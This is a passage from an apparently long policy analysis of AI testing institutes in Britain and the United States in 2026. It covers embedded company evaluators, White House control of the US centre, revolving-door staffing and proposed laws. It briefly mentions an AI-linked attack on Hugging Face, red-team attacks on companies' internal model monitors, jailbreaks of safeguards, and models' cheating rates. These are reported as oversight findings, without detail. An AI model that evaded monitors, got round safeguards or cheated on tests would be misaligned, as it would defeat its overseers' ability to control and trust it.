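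A pre-release test also comes too late to prevent anything that happens while the developer is using the model internally. No check shortly before launch could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, which began with a test inside OpenAI. OpenAI has since made its own alignment tests a condition of using models like GPT-6 Astra internally. The UK institute has also begun to work on this problem by attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their models internally, but it does so by invitation.

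### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators a kind of access that neither institute is known to have. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them.

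OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks deeper than OpenAI's with its assessors. Six people who see what an employee sees can follow a model from training through internal use, and may notice a problem that nobody thought to write a test for. OpenAI's assessors work within agreed limits, so they could miss a problem that falls between their areas. But four organisations with different specialities are harder to mislead than one, and OpenAI's plan doesn't depend on the judgement of six people.

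Either arrangement deals with internal use and hidden reasoning better than a few weeks of testing a nearly finished model. But the comparison with bank examiners makes both companies' arrangements look more independent than they are, since a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them. Private evaluators also generally lack the classified knowledge that government specialists bring to weapons tests. It would be sensible for governments to concentrate on weapons tests and read the embedded evaluators' unredacted findings on the rest, but neither announcement promises governments access to those findings.

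### Who acted on the findings in June 2026

The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offer the best available evidence of whether American officials use the US centre's results. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that the testing and briefing had little influence on the decision.

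Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June to warn that users could jailbreak the models. The government imposed the controls the following night. An administration official said Anthropic had known about the risk and released Fable anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release.

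Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened the company with export controls over a foreign firm's access to Mythos, because the White House linked the firm to the Chinese Communist Party. Officials also complained to Axios about Anthropic's attitude. So the jailbreak was only part of the reason, and a fuller report from the US centre might not have changed the outcome.

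The centre did more once the models were offline. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and the centre tested the repaired safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted the controls. But Transformer attributes the pressure to restore access to Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

According to Transformer, the UK institute has more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice to businesses. But most of the frontier models it tests belong to American companies, and when the US government switched off Fable 5, British users lost access too.

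## How to judge independence: from the developers and from the government

A testing body can lose its independence to the companies it examines or to the government that runs it. Companies threaten that independence through regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Governments can interfere more directly, because they appoint the body's leaders and can decide what it publishes. Critics have worried about capture since 2023, but most of the interference on record in 2026 came from the White House.

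### Staff from the companies

Several of the institutes' best-known people came from companies whose models they then tested. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and became the US centre's head of AI safety in 2024. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the British team in 2023 and is now its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British team around the start of 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, moved in the other direction. She announced the centre's 2024 agreement with Anthropic, then left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic within months.

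This movement of staff, known as the revolving door, can bias a test even if everyone involved is honest. Evaluators may give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or avoid annoying a company that might later offer them several times their government salary. But AI companies also hire people who can break their models, so an ambitious evaluator may benefit from finding an embarrassing flaw. The conflict is more sensitive for directors, because they negotiate the terms on which a company hands over its models. No public evidence suggests that Kelly went easy on Anthropic, but outsiders did not see the negotiations.

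The usual defence, that the skills exist almost nowhere else, is largely true of elicitation and of testing for loss of control, since few people outside the big developers have trained a frontier model. It is less true of weapons and cyberattacks, where intelligence agencies have their own experts. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director from September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to the government's biography, *Interim Director*.

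Governments often limit such conflicts through recusal, which keeps officials away from matters that involve a former employer, and cooling-off periods, which delay their move to a new one. Both are difficult for a small team. If the only person at the US centre who understands a company's training methods has to stay out of that company's tests, the tests will be worse. A long cooling-off period would deter engineers who expect to return to industry. Disclosure is easier. An institute could state in each evaluation how many evaluators had worked for the developer or held its shares.

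Britain is already debating the limits of recusal at another public body, the government research funding agency ARIA. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intends to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in September, and has asked the AI minister whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

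### Access and company resources

Developers' strongest hold over an institute is their ability to withhold the next model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a British test. Later reports suggest the US government was responsible, though at first it looked like the company's own decision. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico story that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies".

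The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. It now needs the goodwill of a foreign government as well as the companies.

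Company resources could also lead to capture. In December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House science committee complained that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety groups through its new institute but had not explained how it would choose them. They feared that an agency too poor to do its own research would let others shape that research.

The British sums are much larger. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). The companies are contributing in kind rather than in cash (Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). OpenAI is giving computing and model credits, and Anthropic is giving model credits, access and technical support.

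The gift goes to a non-profit lab, separate from the UK institute, that will work on detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments, so it does not pay for anyone to test the donors' models. But it will make part of Britain's defence against disease depend on products from two companies whose models the institute is supposed to criticise.

Nvidia has also pledged $250 million of computing power to AI safety research in the UK. That is about £186 million, or three years of the institute's planned core funding. If much of it reaches the institute, a company that sells chips to AI developers will supply a large part of the institute's computing power.

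### Is there evidence of capture?

Capture by developers would show up in an institute's findings. The institute might soften a report after hearing from the developer, or withhold a serious flaw until after the launch. It might also judge its partners more gently than it judges companies that give it nothing. The UK institute's record shows little sign of this. It found ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and it published cheating rates for five American models, although it depends on American developers for access.

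This evidence is incomplete because many pre-release results appear only in the developers' own system cards. The developer chooses what to include, and outsiders cannot compare the summary with the full report. Private evaluators have a similar problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

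The US centre is harder to judge. Its public focus on Chinese models could mean that American companies have captured it, but orders from the White House explain that focus at least as well. ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may value the centre's expertise, or it may prefer a friendly examiner to a regulator.

### White House control of the US centre

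In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became head of the centre. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Concern about conflicts of interest could have justified keeping Burns away from Anthropic's models, but dismissal went much further. The administration has announced no general rule against hiring from AI companies.

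At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had made it six months earlier.

In May the centre deleted its announcement of the three new testing agreements a few days after posting it. Gold's sources said the White House requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had not yet signed. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

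In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months in the job, and nobody has given a public reason.

Under the plan reported in October, the three senior officials moving to the White House would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The two reports may describe the same arrangement. The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

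### The case for secrecy and closeness

There is a serious argument for keeping some results secret. Criminals could use a report on which attacks a model can carry out to choose a model, and tests for weapons knowledge rely on classified material. Some officials would go further and route testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), which already works with the centre. Others told Gold that only the centre has the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

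Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for results. In July the centre published Kimi K3's success rates in cyber tests, so the administration evidently did not think such figures too dangerous to publish. American developers publish similar figures in their system cards, which weakens any argument officials might make that the centre's results would show rivals how strong American models are.

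Moving closer to the president might also help the centre. ABC News reports the view that the move could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, though no increase in funding had been announced by November. The June shutdown of Fable 5 is some evidence that closeness would help, since the centre had tested the model but had little influence on the decision. A centre whose leaders work in the White House might at least be listened to. But the first people to see an unwelcome finding would also decide whether anyone else sees it.

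Members of both parties have objected to the publication order. In a letter dated 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd told Cairncross and Kratsios that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supports the NSA's role and asked only that the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves the White House to decide what is possible.

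Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He objected to the centre's lack of a permanent director and asked why the White House had blocked the centre's reports. His main complaint about publication was that the centre's latest evaluations left out results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study both and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

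### What the centre still publishes

The centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and its draft guide to measuring uplift after the June order, so the November story's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong.

No new report by the centre devoted to an American model had surfaced by early December. This loss is narrower, but it matters more to American users. The public can read about weak safeguards in Chinese models, but for American ones it has to rely on the developers, the UK institute and private evaluators.

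A wish to protect American companies or secrets could explain that gap. Neither motive easily explains why the centre would leave out findings on Chinese propaganda, which would embarrass only Chinese developers. The change may have come from diplomacy, a staff shortage or a decision to concentrate on cyberattacks, and the administration has not said which.

### The British institute and its ministers

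The UK institute also has close ties to political leaders. Its staff include Leung, who advises the current prime minister, and Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. Ministers can change what the institute studies, as they did when they renamed it in 2025.

Ros Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), published in The House, a magazine about Parliament, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Politicians who want tougher rules may ask the institute to help police companies whose goodwill it needs for its next test.

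The best recent evidence of the institute's freedom to speak is its directors' letter to Burnham, dated 29 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they stressed how uncertain this was. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

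Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Downing Street published it. The US centre has issued no comparable public warning. But the letter also suited the prime minister, who was preparing to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham told the committee that the new position came from the institute and from direct talks with AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some of these companies had said intervention was needed.

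The letter shows that the institute can raise an alarm when ministers are willing to hear it. A finding that embarrassed the government, such as a dangerous flaw in a model that a department had just bought, would be a harder test of its independence, but there is no clear example on the public record.

### Proposals for more independence

Ministers and officials created both institutes without passing a law, and their successors could close them the same way. Establishing them in law would make that harder. In late June, the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do this for the US centre. According to Transformer, the bill would write the centre's current work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST.

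The draft Great American AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also license private organisations to audit AI models. The sponsors had not introduced the bill by July, and most Democrats objected to the breadth of a provision that would override state AI laws. By early December, there were no reports that either bill had become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

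Legal status alone would not have prevented the events of 2026, because a law that only lists the centre's tasks does not stop a president from dismissing its director or a commerce secretary from inviting the White House to manage it. Congress would also have to protect the director's job and specify who can overrule the evaluators.

Moving the centre out of NIST has a similar weakness, because the pressure came from above NIST. If the centre stayed in the Commerce Department, the same secretary would still be in charge. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, but the Department of War has spent much of the year in a legal fight with Anthropic, which would make it a poor judge of that company's models.

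A guaranteed right to publish would deal more directly with the June order. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, unless a named official certified in writing that publication would endanger security. Officials might certify this too readily. As long as testing is voluntary, developers might also share less if the results could be published, so the centre would need a right of access as well.

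Neither institute has that right. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps in British law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Parliament could require a model to be tested before it is sold in Britain, but it would have more trouble obtaining an unreleased model from an American company whose government had asked the company to refuse.

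The newest American remedy does not involve the centre. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Unlike the centre's announced testing agreements, the arrangement covers Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft.

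Like the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, auditors could examine internal use, but the company that hires them can also replace them. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The draft Great American AI Act would at least require auditors to be licensed, but would not oblige companies to act on their recommendations.
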